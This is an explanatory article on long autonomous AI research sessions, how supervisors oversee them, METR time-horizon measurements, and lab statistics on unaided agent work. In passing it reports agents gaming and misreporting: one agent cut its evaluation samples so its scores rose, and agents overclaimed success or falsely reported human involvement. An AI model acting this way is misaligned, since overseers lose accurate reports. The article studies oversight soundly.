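# Autonomy in long AI research sessions and the shrinking role of the human supervisor

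## What a long research session is and what its supervisor does

In a long AI research session, a language model does research mostly by itself for hours or days. It reads papers and code, writes programs, runs experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next. A person starts the session and is responsible for the results, but may say very little while it runs. Early chatbots answered one question at a time, and researchers had to apply each answer themselves. Models that can run commands on a computer now do that work, and they make some of the choices that researchers used to make along the way.

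*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), a practical guide from a group in Berlin, describes one such session. The group gave a language model the open question of whether spare memory could improve Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training). The session ran for over twenty hours without human intervention and covered more than 40 experiments, several at a time on separate GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The best variant improved on Muon by about 5% in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text. A session's running time is a poor guide to how much work the model has done. In this one, the model was idle most of the time, waiting for training runs to finish. A screenshot in the guide shows a session 8 hours and 39 minutes old with a token count of only 39,300 (tokens are the word fragments that models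 read and write).

### How an agent works through a session

*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, published by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". On each pass through the loop, the model receives its instructions and a record of everything so far, then writes either a message to the person or a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a script. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the output to the record. The model then runs again on the longer record.

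The passes continue until the model writes a message that requests no tool or the person interrupts. A turn is everything between one human message and the next, and a session is one or more turns. The length of a turn depends partly on the model's instructions. Zimmer and colleagues found that their agents kept stopping to ask whether to continue, even with a long list of experiments still to run. They added a written rule that the agents should finish every task that needs no input from the user, then report once. They also impose a larger loop on top of these passes, with eight steps for each experiment: explore, plan, implement, evaluate, analyze, record, commit, and iterate.

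A session of several hours can produce more text than fits in a model's context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. Recall of details gets gradually worse as the window fills, even before it is full, an effect known as context rot. One reason is that in a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every token can bear on every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs and the model's attention spreads thinner as the text grows. Another is that models are trained on fewer long sequences than short ones.

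Compaction is usually the first remedy. As the window nears its limit, the model summarizes the session so far and the harness opens a fresh window with the summary in it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the fresh window also includes the five files the agent opened most recently. The summary keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs and drops old tool output. It may also drop a detail that looked trivial in hour two but turns out to matter in hour nine.

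Files last longer than summaries, so in the Berlin framework the agent keeps a running report, a to-do list of open questions and unverified claims, and a log in Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, with one entry per experiment. It rereads all three after every reset. Without a firm rule to write things down, the agent ran experiments, held the results only in its context window, and lost them at the next compaction. The files matter just as much to the supervisor, who may return after twenty hours and read the report instead of the full record of the session. The supervisor's evidence is then largely the same document that the agent wrote to serve as its own memory.

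An agent can also hand parts of the work to subagents, each starting with a clean window. A subagent may go through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. This keeps the main window clear, but it adds another layer of summary between the raw results and anyone who wants to check them.

All this machinery becomes outdated quickly. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. The article cites this as an example of how assumptions about what a model can't do become outdated as models improve.

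### The supervisor's six jobs

The supervisor is the person who assigned the agent its work and is responsible for the result. A supervisor has six jobs and can give up some while keeping others.

The first job is choosing the problem. In the Berlin framework, the researcher supplies a question, the tools and data to study it, and any earlier work. The agent asks clarifying questions and drafts a plan for approval. Choosing the next step, such as which experiment to run or which idea to drop, is a separate job that recurs after every result.

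Permitting actions means letting the agent run a command, change a file or use computing time. Some people approve each action, while others turn on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking. Zimmer and colleagues run their agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off container that protects the rest of the machine, so the researcher grants much of the permission once, in advance, by deciding what goes inside.

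Correcting errors takes more attention. One of the Berlin agents ran out of GPU memory and concluded that the method it was testing "doesn't scale". The memory ran out because the code built a large matrix it didn't need, and once that was removed, the method clearly beat the baseline. Another time, an agent changed the number of evaluation samples to save time, which happened to make its scores look better. The group wrote standing rules to prevent failures like these, so some of the correction now happens before the session starts.

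Judging results means working out whether a finding is true and how much it matters. The Berlin agents often reported a small gain as a success without checking how large a gain was possible. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates models as superhuman at reading logs but still weak at telling causation from correlation when they look for the cause of a failure. An agent's fluent diagnosis may therefore rest on two events that merely happened together.

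The supervisor's last job is to decide what to do with the results. After the Muon session, Zimmer and colleagues knew of several other papers with closely related ideas and had tested only one model architecture on one dataset. They presented the findings as initial directions to build on, and said that a standalone publication would need a deeper search of earlier work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering. Engineering includes writing code and overseeing training. Diagnosing a crashed training run is engineering, but someone still has to form a hypothesis and choose a test for it.

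### An invented session

What follows is an invented example, with the supervisor's jobs marked in italics.

A researcher is training a language model on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. The run has crashed twice at step 12,000 with an out-of-memory error. She opens an agent in the project folder, turns on auto-approve for reading files and running short tests (*permitting actions*), and asks it why the run crashes (*choosing the problem*).

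The agent works for 35 minutes, during which she does none of the six jobs. It finds in the logs that memory use starts at 52 gigabytes per GPU and rises by 1.2 gigabytes at every evaluation, a check of the model's quality that runs every 500 steps. The 24th evaluation, at step 12,000, pushes the total past 80 gigabytes. The code history shows that the team switched to a new evaluation script the week before. The agent reports that the new script is probably failing to release memory. As its next sub-task, it proposes restoring the old script, resuming from the copy of the model saved at step 10,000, and seeing whether the run gets past step 12,000. The test needs all eight GPUs for three hours.

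The researcher replies "yes, go ahead". Her reply releases the GPUs, which auto-approve did not cover (*permitting actions*). It is harder to say whether she is also *choosing the next step*, because the agent picked the step and she endorsed it without changing it.

Three hours later the agent reports that the run has passed step 12,000 and that the old script fixed the crash. She checks the memory log before accepting this (*judging results*). Memory use has still grown by 1.2 gigabytes at each of the four evaluations since the restart. Restarting cleared the memory, so the run would have passed step 12,000 with either script. She tells the agent that the leak is still there (*correcting errors*) and that it should try the previous version of the training library, which the team also upgraded that week (*choosing the next step*). She checks the log again and sees that memory stays flat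 with the old library (*judging results*). She then goes back to that version, restarts the full run and sends a bug report to the library's maintainers (*deciding what to do with the results*).

The flaw in the test was visible in the proposal before she approved it, but she caught it only when she read the log, after the test had used eight GPUs for three hours. She sent two messages after her opening question. The first, "Yes, go ahead", let the agent carry on as it had proposed. The second, about the library, was an intervention, a human message or action that corrects, redirects, interrupts or takes over the agent's work. It was also steering, since it changed what the agent did next. Counting all her messages would therefore overstate how often she intervened.

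### Three meanings of "unprompted"

When people say an agent worked "unprompted", they may mean only that it kept going without a pause. The twenty-hour Muon session was unprompted in this sense. The researchers had set the question beforehand, and nobody had to tell the agent to continue.

They may also mean that the agent proposed the next task. The Berlin report template makes this routine by requiring a "next steps" field at the end of every experiment's entry. In the Muon session, the task allowed the agent extra memory, but the agent chose to look for a variant that needed none. It found one with a gain of about 4.8%, nearly as good as the full method. Proposing tasks is separate from carrying on unattended, since an agent can work through a fixed list all night without proposing anything, or propose every step and wait ten minutes for each reply.

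In a third sense, the agent acted outside its task. In the invented session, it would have done this if it had killed a colleague's job to free up GPUs. The Berlin agent that changed its evaluation samples came close, because it altered its own test. Acting outside the task is a problem of misbehaviour and containment, and it can happen within a minute, even under a watchful supervisor. The supervisor's role shrinks instead because agents carry on working and make proposals, both with full permission.

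### Two scales of autonomy

Researchers have tried to quantify how much of the work agents have taken over. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from automation level 0 (AL0) to 5 (AL5). O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. One group of tasks in the paper, "monitoring runs", covers catching problems in a training run and getting it working properly again, which is the work in the invented session. Zimmer and colleagues use levels from 0 to 4 and rate ways of working rather than individual tasks.

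| Level | Epoch AI: how far AI automates a task | Zimmer and colleagues: how a researcher works with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used: AI adds nothing | Classical: the researcher does everything without AI |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Consultant: a chatbot answers; the researcher asks and evaluates |
| 2 | Assists: meaningful speed-ups on parts of the task; a human mostly drives and reviews everything | Typist: AI writes code or text but does not run it; the researcher reviews and decides |
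| 3 | Collaborates: AI does large chunks under close direction; a human makes the calls | Collaborator: an agent carries out a task; the researcher reviews each output and assigns the next task |
| 4 | Leads: AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a human supervises, corrects course and approves | Research associate: an agent runs experiment after experiment under a plan; the researcher steers and audits |
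| 5 | Autonomous: end to end with little or no human involvement | No such level |

The invented session sits at Level 3 on the Berlin scale because the agent stopped after each piece of work and waited for the researcher. A Level 4 agent would have gone straight from its first diagnosis to the eight-GPU test. The session fits Level 3 poorly in one respect, because the researcher is supposed to decide what to do and the agent how to do it, but here the agent proposed what to do first and the researcher approved it.

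On Epoch AI's scale, the session looks like AL4. The researcher made a high-level request, the agent did nearly all of the investigating, and she supervised, corrected its course once and approved the outcome. Someone could argue for AL3 because her decision led to the discovery of the real cause. Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are "quite subjective".

The two scales treat the agent's pause between experiments differently. If the researcher had told the agent at the outset to run whatever tests it liked and report in the morning, the session would be at Level 4 on the Berlin scale, where the defining change is that the agent no longer waits between experiments. Epoch AI's rating could stay at AL4, because the request and the agent's share of the work would be much the same. The scales also use some of the same terms to mean different things. A Berlin "collaborator" implements and executes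 the whole task, and if the person only supervises and approves, Epoch AI's rubric would class that role as leading.

They also differ at the top, where Zimmer and colleagues treat periodic human review as integral to Level 4, their highest level, while AL5 can require no person at all. The Muon session was Level 4 throughout. Its AL ratings would vary by task. Running the experiments might reach AL5, but establishing whether the findings were new would rate much lower, because the researchers did not trust the agent's literature search to settle that.

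Rating task by task also limits what "leads" can mean. Under Epoch AI's rubric, an agent leads on debugging if it does most of the debugging, no matter who decided that the bug was worth the time. Leading involves choosing a direction only when the task is itself a choice of direction, like deciding which experiment to run next. The rubric therefore requires less than Wheatley (2026) suggested in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, which described the move from "collaborates" to "leads" as AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The same caution about "leads" applies to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the source of the 26 percent figure that Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

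Neither scale has a separate category for the reply "yes, go ahead". At Level 3 it counts as assigning the next task, and at AL4 it counts as supervision. The classification is the same whether the researcher weighed other tests and preferred this one or deferred to the agent when she would otherwise have chosen differently.

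## How long a model can work alone and how long people let it

The researcher in the invented session left her agent alone twice, first for 35 minutes and then for three hours. These are running times, or how long an agent works by the clock before a person acts. News reports about AI autonomy usually quote the time horizon instead. This is the length of task that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, whether the model itself needs ten minutes or a whole day.

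Both quantities are measured in hours, so people mix them up. In a note on the limits of the time horizon, METR (2026), the nonprofit that devised the measure, explains that it refers to the amount of human labour, done in sequence, that a model can replace with a 50% success rate, not to how long the model can work independently. Models that succeed are usually much faster than people. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyzes data from companies that use Claude Code, nevertheless cites METR's trend as a reason to expect agents that can "run for as long as 4 hours on a single task" by the end of 2026. The trend doesn't support such a forecast, because running time depends on how quickly the model generates text, how much of the work it splits among subagents and how long it waits for other programs. Some experiments count only the person's own working time. METR's *Measuring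 AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, allowed each participant eight hours of it.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR gives research and software engineering tasks to people with the relevant expertise and times them. It defines a task's length as the average time of people's successful attempts. Models then work on the same tasks, and METR records how often each model succeeds. A typical model completes nearly every task that takes a person a minute or two, and its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

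METR then fits a curve to each model's results, of the form

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *H* is the model's 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *H*, *p* is one half. The 80% horizon is the point on the same curve where *p* is 0.8, so it is always shorter.

The weak point of METR's time-horizon measurements is the human timing of long tasks. The suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Recent models pass most of the shorter tasks, so the long ones matter most for measuring them.

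The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for the model by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 models. Difficulty for the models barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 with fairly little improvement, but the same tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes much more.

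### From minutes to a working week

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents evidence that the abilities most useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the older suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

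That rate is faster than the long-run trend. METR estimates that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The Time Horizon 1.1 estimate of the doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between those two.

Earlier values went out of date quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March.

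| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
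| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | – | Faisal |

Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. A working week is about 40 hours, so the trend has reached the upper end of the forecast.

Recent models are hard to measure, and their confidence intervals are wide. The top of the interval is about four times the bottom for Opus 4.5 and more than twelve times for Opus 4.6. To find where a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and the older suite had few of them left. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities. Adding harder tasks is slow, since one human attempt at a 40-hour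 task takes an expert a full week. METR also warns on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new estimates, that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited.

The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. The re-analysis could not test one possible bias in the trend. If METR gave its longer tasks to more skilled people, the human times for those tasks would be too short relative to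 those for the easier tasks, and the true growth rate would be different.

### What 50% leaves to chance

Someone who leaves an agent running overnight will usually want a better than 50% chance of success, which means giving it shorter tasks. How much shorter depends on how failures are distributed over a task. The simplest assumption is that the model is equally likely to fail in each hour of the task, measured in human working time.

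If a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours, or two days' work, and the same chance *q* of getting through each hour, then *q*^16 = 1/2. This gives *q* = 2^(-1/16), or about 0.958, which is a failure rate of roughly 4% an hour. The model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *h* hours is 2^(-*h*/16). That chance is 80% for a task of about 5.2 hours and 99% for a task of about 0.23 hours, or 14 minutes.

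A constant failure rate doesn't account for how much real tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A model may almost always fail some ten-minute tasks and almost always complete some ten-hour ones. This variation makes failures on short tasks more common than a constant rate predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. If the 16-hour model's success fell off at the same pace as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon on METR's curve would be about 2.9 hours and its 99% horizon under four minutes. On tasks longer than its 50% horizon, the model would do better on this curve than at a constant rate, completing a 40-hour task 32% of the time rather than 18%.

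The formula also doesn't account for recovery. An agent that notices a bad result and backs up can still complete the task. A supervisor can also catch the error, though METR's tests have no supervisor. Errors can also pile up, for instance when a session loses a detail at compaction and every later step proceeds without it.

Reliability on real work may be much lower still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. For the best models on 1 September, the extrapolated 80% horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the ratios drop to 33 and 41.

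The 26.7-hour figure is converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR did not measure it, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Some of the tasks employees set may also be impossible, a problem that a curated suite avoids. But Newsroom America notes that OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, and only a very large conversion error could explain a thirtyfold gap.

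### Research without an automatic check

Time horizons are measured mostly on tasks that a program can score. Developers have also used automatic scoring to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and this has produced fast gains in coding and mathematics. Such training is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction, so a long horizon on checkable tasks may not carry over to the choices a researcher makes between experiments.

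METR has been adding tasks that come closer to those choices. One is Sunlight, which METR (2026) describes as a test of an agent's ability to conduct open-ended research and write a report on it. METR included it among its checks on Claude Mythos 5.1 before the September release. METR reported that on an open-ended research task a few months earlier, Mythos 5 had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions on hard tasks. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

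METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this mainly on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development but thought it unlikely. It formed these views by 23 September, before it finished a wider assessment of research inside Anthropic that drew on much more internal information.

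METR no longer evaluates models mainly by timing them against people. For Mythos 5.1, its primary evidence was information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. To assess whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, METR (2026) ran five tasks over ten business days and combined the results with other information. METR takes no payment for this work, but Anthropic can review and edit the summaries before METR signs off on them.

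For the November update, METR also tested judgement by asking models to design new AI evaluations, the kind of work its own researchers do. Its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal writes that none of the best models cleared METR's bar on judgement-heavy work, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" a year ago. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers behind the update, expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-check tasks.

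Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a similar check that Epoch AI ran in November, giving six models real tasks from its own office work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. The check covers only one organization's work and standard, but the result is consistent with METR's, because METR's best-known figure is measured at a 50% success rate and an employee who failed half of all assignments would not keep most jobs for long.

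### How long people let Claude Code run

The most detailed evidence on running time is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which covers millions of interactions from two sources. Claude Code provides whole sessions, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for software. Anthropic's public API covers thousands of customers building their own agents, but Anthropic can analyze only individual tool uses there and can't join them into sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the interactions and the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

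Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly all the growth was in the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42. Anthropic guesses that it fell because of a rapid influx of new users and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. The twenty-hour Muon session would be far out in the tail of this distribution.

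Claude Code asks permission for each action unless the user changes the setting. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in supervision as people gain experience, from approving each step in advance to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, since a beginner can refuse a command at the permission prompt instead of interrupting. But the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns is weaker evidence of close watching than it looks, because longer turns leave more time for an interruption. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need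 more human input anyway.

People interrupt Claude for several reasons, not only to correct it. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% came from people adding technical context or correcting something. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the person already had enough help, and in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing the code.

Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the task. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). In another 11% of stops, it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic treats these pauses as a form of oversight that comes from the model, though it concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless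 questions. A written rule like the Berlin group's can also easily prevent the pauses.

On the public API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool uses on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving every step gets less practical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

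### Whether people hold agents back

Anthropic concludes from these results that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". Its evidence is the steady growth of the longest turns, data on its own staff, and a comparison with METR's time horizons.

The weakest of these is Anthropic's comparison of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 42 minutes of the longest turns. The first figure is how long the work would take a person, and the second is how long the model ran. Anthropic acknowledges this and says in a footnote that it is not trying to reason across the two measures, but its main text still concludes that they suggest models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

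Comparing the two figures requires knowing how fast Claude works relative to a person. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, about seven times 42. If Claude works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn contains about as much work as the model can complete with a 50% chance of success. If it works faster, the longest turns exceed its 50% horizon, and people are giving it more work than it can reliably handle. If it spends most of the turn waiting, the turn may contain very little work. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process, and another that did little more than check on something every ten minutes.

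The median turn is even less informative, because a 45-second turn may only mean that someone asked for a one-line fix, not that they restricted the agent. Even someone with a five-hour task has good reason to check the agent's work at intervals shorter than its 50% horizon. At the constant failure rate assumed in the earlier example, Opus 4.5 would be 95% reliable only on tasks that take a human about 21 minutes.

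The steady growth of the longest turns is better evidence. Anthropic argues that if capability alone set the length of these turns, it would jump with each new model, but it rose smoothly between releases. This suggests that the same model could work for longer than people had been letting it. But the data don't show how well the longer turns went. Outside data also look less smooth. In Jellyfish Research's figures from spring 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length for Claude Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes soon after people adopted the model, then settled near 90, within the range of its predecessor.

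The same figures show that people already leave the model to work mostly alone in the longest turns. In 83% of them, the person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of ordinary short turns. These long turns averaged about 0.4 commits (saved sets of changes to the code) each, so at least six in ten produced none. A long turn therefore doesn't guarantee finished work, though one without a commit may still have been useful, for instance if it tracked down a bug.

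Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from its own staff, because that data includes outcomes. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Claude judged both how difficult the tasks were and whether they succeeded. Anthropic also released better models during those months, which could explain both changes, so people may be keeping pace with the models. Anthropic did not test how the same sessions would have gone with fewer interventions, which it would need to know to show that people lag behind.

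## How much of the AI labs' own research runs without human help

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need for the work, as in METR's time horizons, so they don't show how long the agents ran. OpenAI published the figures on 18 November, in the second of two reports on its own research. They are more detailed than the staff data Anthropic collected in late 2025, which gave only an average number of interventions per session.

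Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published their own figures, and METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with access to internal data. The numbers are percentages of different things, though they look similar.

### What OpenAI counted

The first report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 6 September and announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for plenty of human help. Over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a human four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) mistakenly described these as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours".

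The September figure is a share of successes, while the 35% in the November report is a share of all tasks in the band, so the other 65% includes both tasks that agents completed with help and tasks that failed. If more than half of the successes in a given month needed help, the total success rate must have been more than twice the unaided rate, which means above 26% in March and above 70% in October. Either the total success rate was that high by October, or the September finding no longer held and most successes were unaided.

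Both sets of rates are well below what the time horizons in METR's tests might suggest. The best models can reportedly finish tasks of about a working week, yet OpenAI's agents had an unaided success rate below 50% even on tasks of two to four hours. Part of the difference is that a task no longer counts as unaided once a researcher steps in, even if the agent would have recovered by itself, whereas nobody steps in during METR's tests. Researchers may also set vaguer tasks than those in a test suite, and they may not use the best model for every task.

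OpenAI also measured its agents' total running time. In mid-August, agents in its research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, roughly equivalent to one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. Use was uneven, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the top tenth using more than $7,000. These figures count everyone in the research organization as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

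Agent-workdays measure how much people use agents, not how well the agents work alone. An agent that runs for 25 hours and needs a correction every hour adds as much to the total as one that runs just as long without any corrections. The total also includes time agents spend waiting, which made up most of the twenty-hour Muon session.

The rate of unaided success varied widely by task. In the November report, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. One likely reason is that a failed training run usually leaves clear signs in the logs, and restarting it quickly tests the fix. Serving code must work under heavy traffic and alongside many other programs, so a mistake may take longer to show up.

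High-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the tokens OpenAI's agents wrote between January and August. For its September report, OpenAI sorted those tokens by Epoch AI's list of research tasks, which runs from deciding what to work on through designing, building, running and analyzing to communicating the findings. Every category grew over the period. Research and infrastructure code was the largest in January, and technical help and run monitoring then rose notably. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical support in one of the main internal channels, and one team stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

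The low planning share fits that description, but tokens are a poor measure of who is planning because a decision can be very short. In the invented session, the agent's proposal to go back to the old evaluation script would take two or three sentences, and a classifier would probably label the whole session "monitoring runs". Agents could choose many next steps while the share of tokens spent on planning barely changed.

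### How a classifier judges success and intervention

OpenAI judges its agents' work with an agentic classifier, a language model that examines and labels each session. For each task, it needs an estimate of how long a person would have taken, a judgment of whether the agent succeeded, and a record of whether anyone intervened.

OpenAI sorts tasks into bands by estimating how long each would take a person, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. The top of each band is twice the bottom, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two moves a task into the next band. Some of the tasks counted as four-to-eight-hour work may be two-hour tasks that looked hard.

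Agents sometimes report success too readily, so the classifier needs evidence from outside the agent's own account to judge success. In the September report, OpenAI measured success only on tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome". In a study of how expertise affects Claude Code sessions, Anthropic similarly counted a session as successful if the person accomplished what they had set out to do, with verifiable evidence such as passing tests or committed work.

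Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can raise or lower the measured rate of unaided completion. Suppose a fifth of all tasks have no clear outcome and agents complete 35% of the rest unaided. The true rate is 28% if all the unclear tasks failed or needed help, and 48% if agents completed them all unaided. Research tasks with no clear outcome are likely to be the more exploratory ones, where agents are weakest, so the lower end seems more plausible.

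Deciding whether a human intervened requires reading their messages. "Yes, go ahead" should not count as an intervention, but "that's wrong, try the old library" should. A question such as "did you check the memory log?" is harder to classify because it may be idle curiosity or a tactful correction that changes what the agent does next.

A session with an error that nobody notices can also count as an unaided success. In the invented session, the agent claimed to have fixed the crash, but memory was still leaking. The session counted as assisted only because the researcher checked the log. If she had accepted the claim, a classifier would have found a request, a fix, a run that got past the point of failure, and no correction, and it could reasonably have recorded a success without intervention.

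The intervention rate therefore falls both when agents make fewer mistakes and when people look less closely. Outcome evidence helps distinguish the two only if it would reveal the mistakes people missed. Human help can also come before the work starts. In the same study of expertise, Anthropic found that the more a person knows about the subject, the more work Claude does per instruction. An expert who puts three warnings in the opening request may never need to intervene, while a beginner with the same agent has to give each warning as the problem comes up.

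### How an easier mix of tasks can raise the success rate

Success rates can also rise because people give agents different work. Sorting tasks by human hours controls for length, but tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty, judging by the 79% and 25% figures.

Consider a hypothetical band of two-to-four-hour tasks that contains only two kinds. Agents succeed unaided on 60% of the easier ones and 20% of the harder ones. In the spring, 10% of the tasks are easier, and the overall rate is

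0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 20% = 24%.

By the autumn, researchers have learned which tasks agents handle well, and the easier kind makes up 65% of the band. The overall rate is now

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 20% = 46%.

The rate has nearly doubled, almost exactly as OpenAI's did, although the agents are no better at either kind of task. One can test for improvement by applying the autumn success rates to the spring mix of tasks, which here gives 24%, the same as the spring rate.

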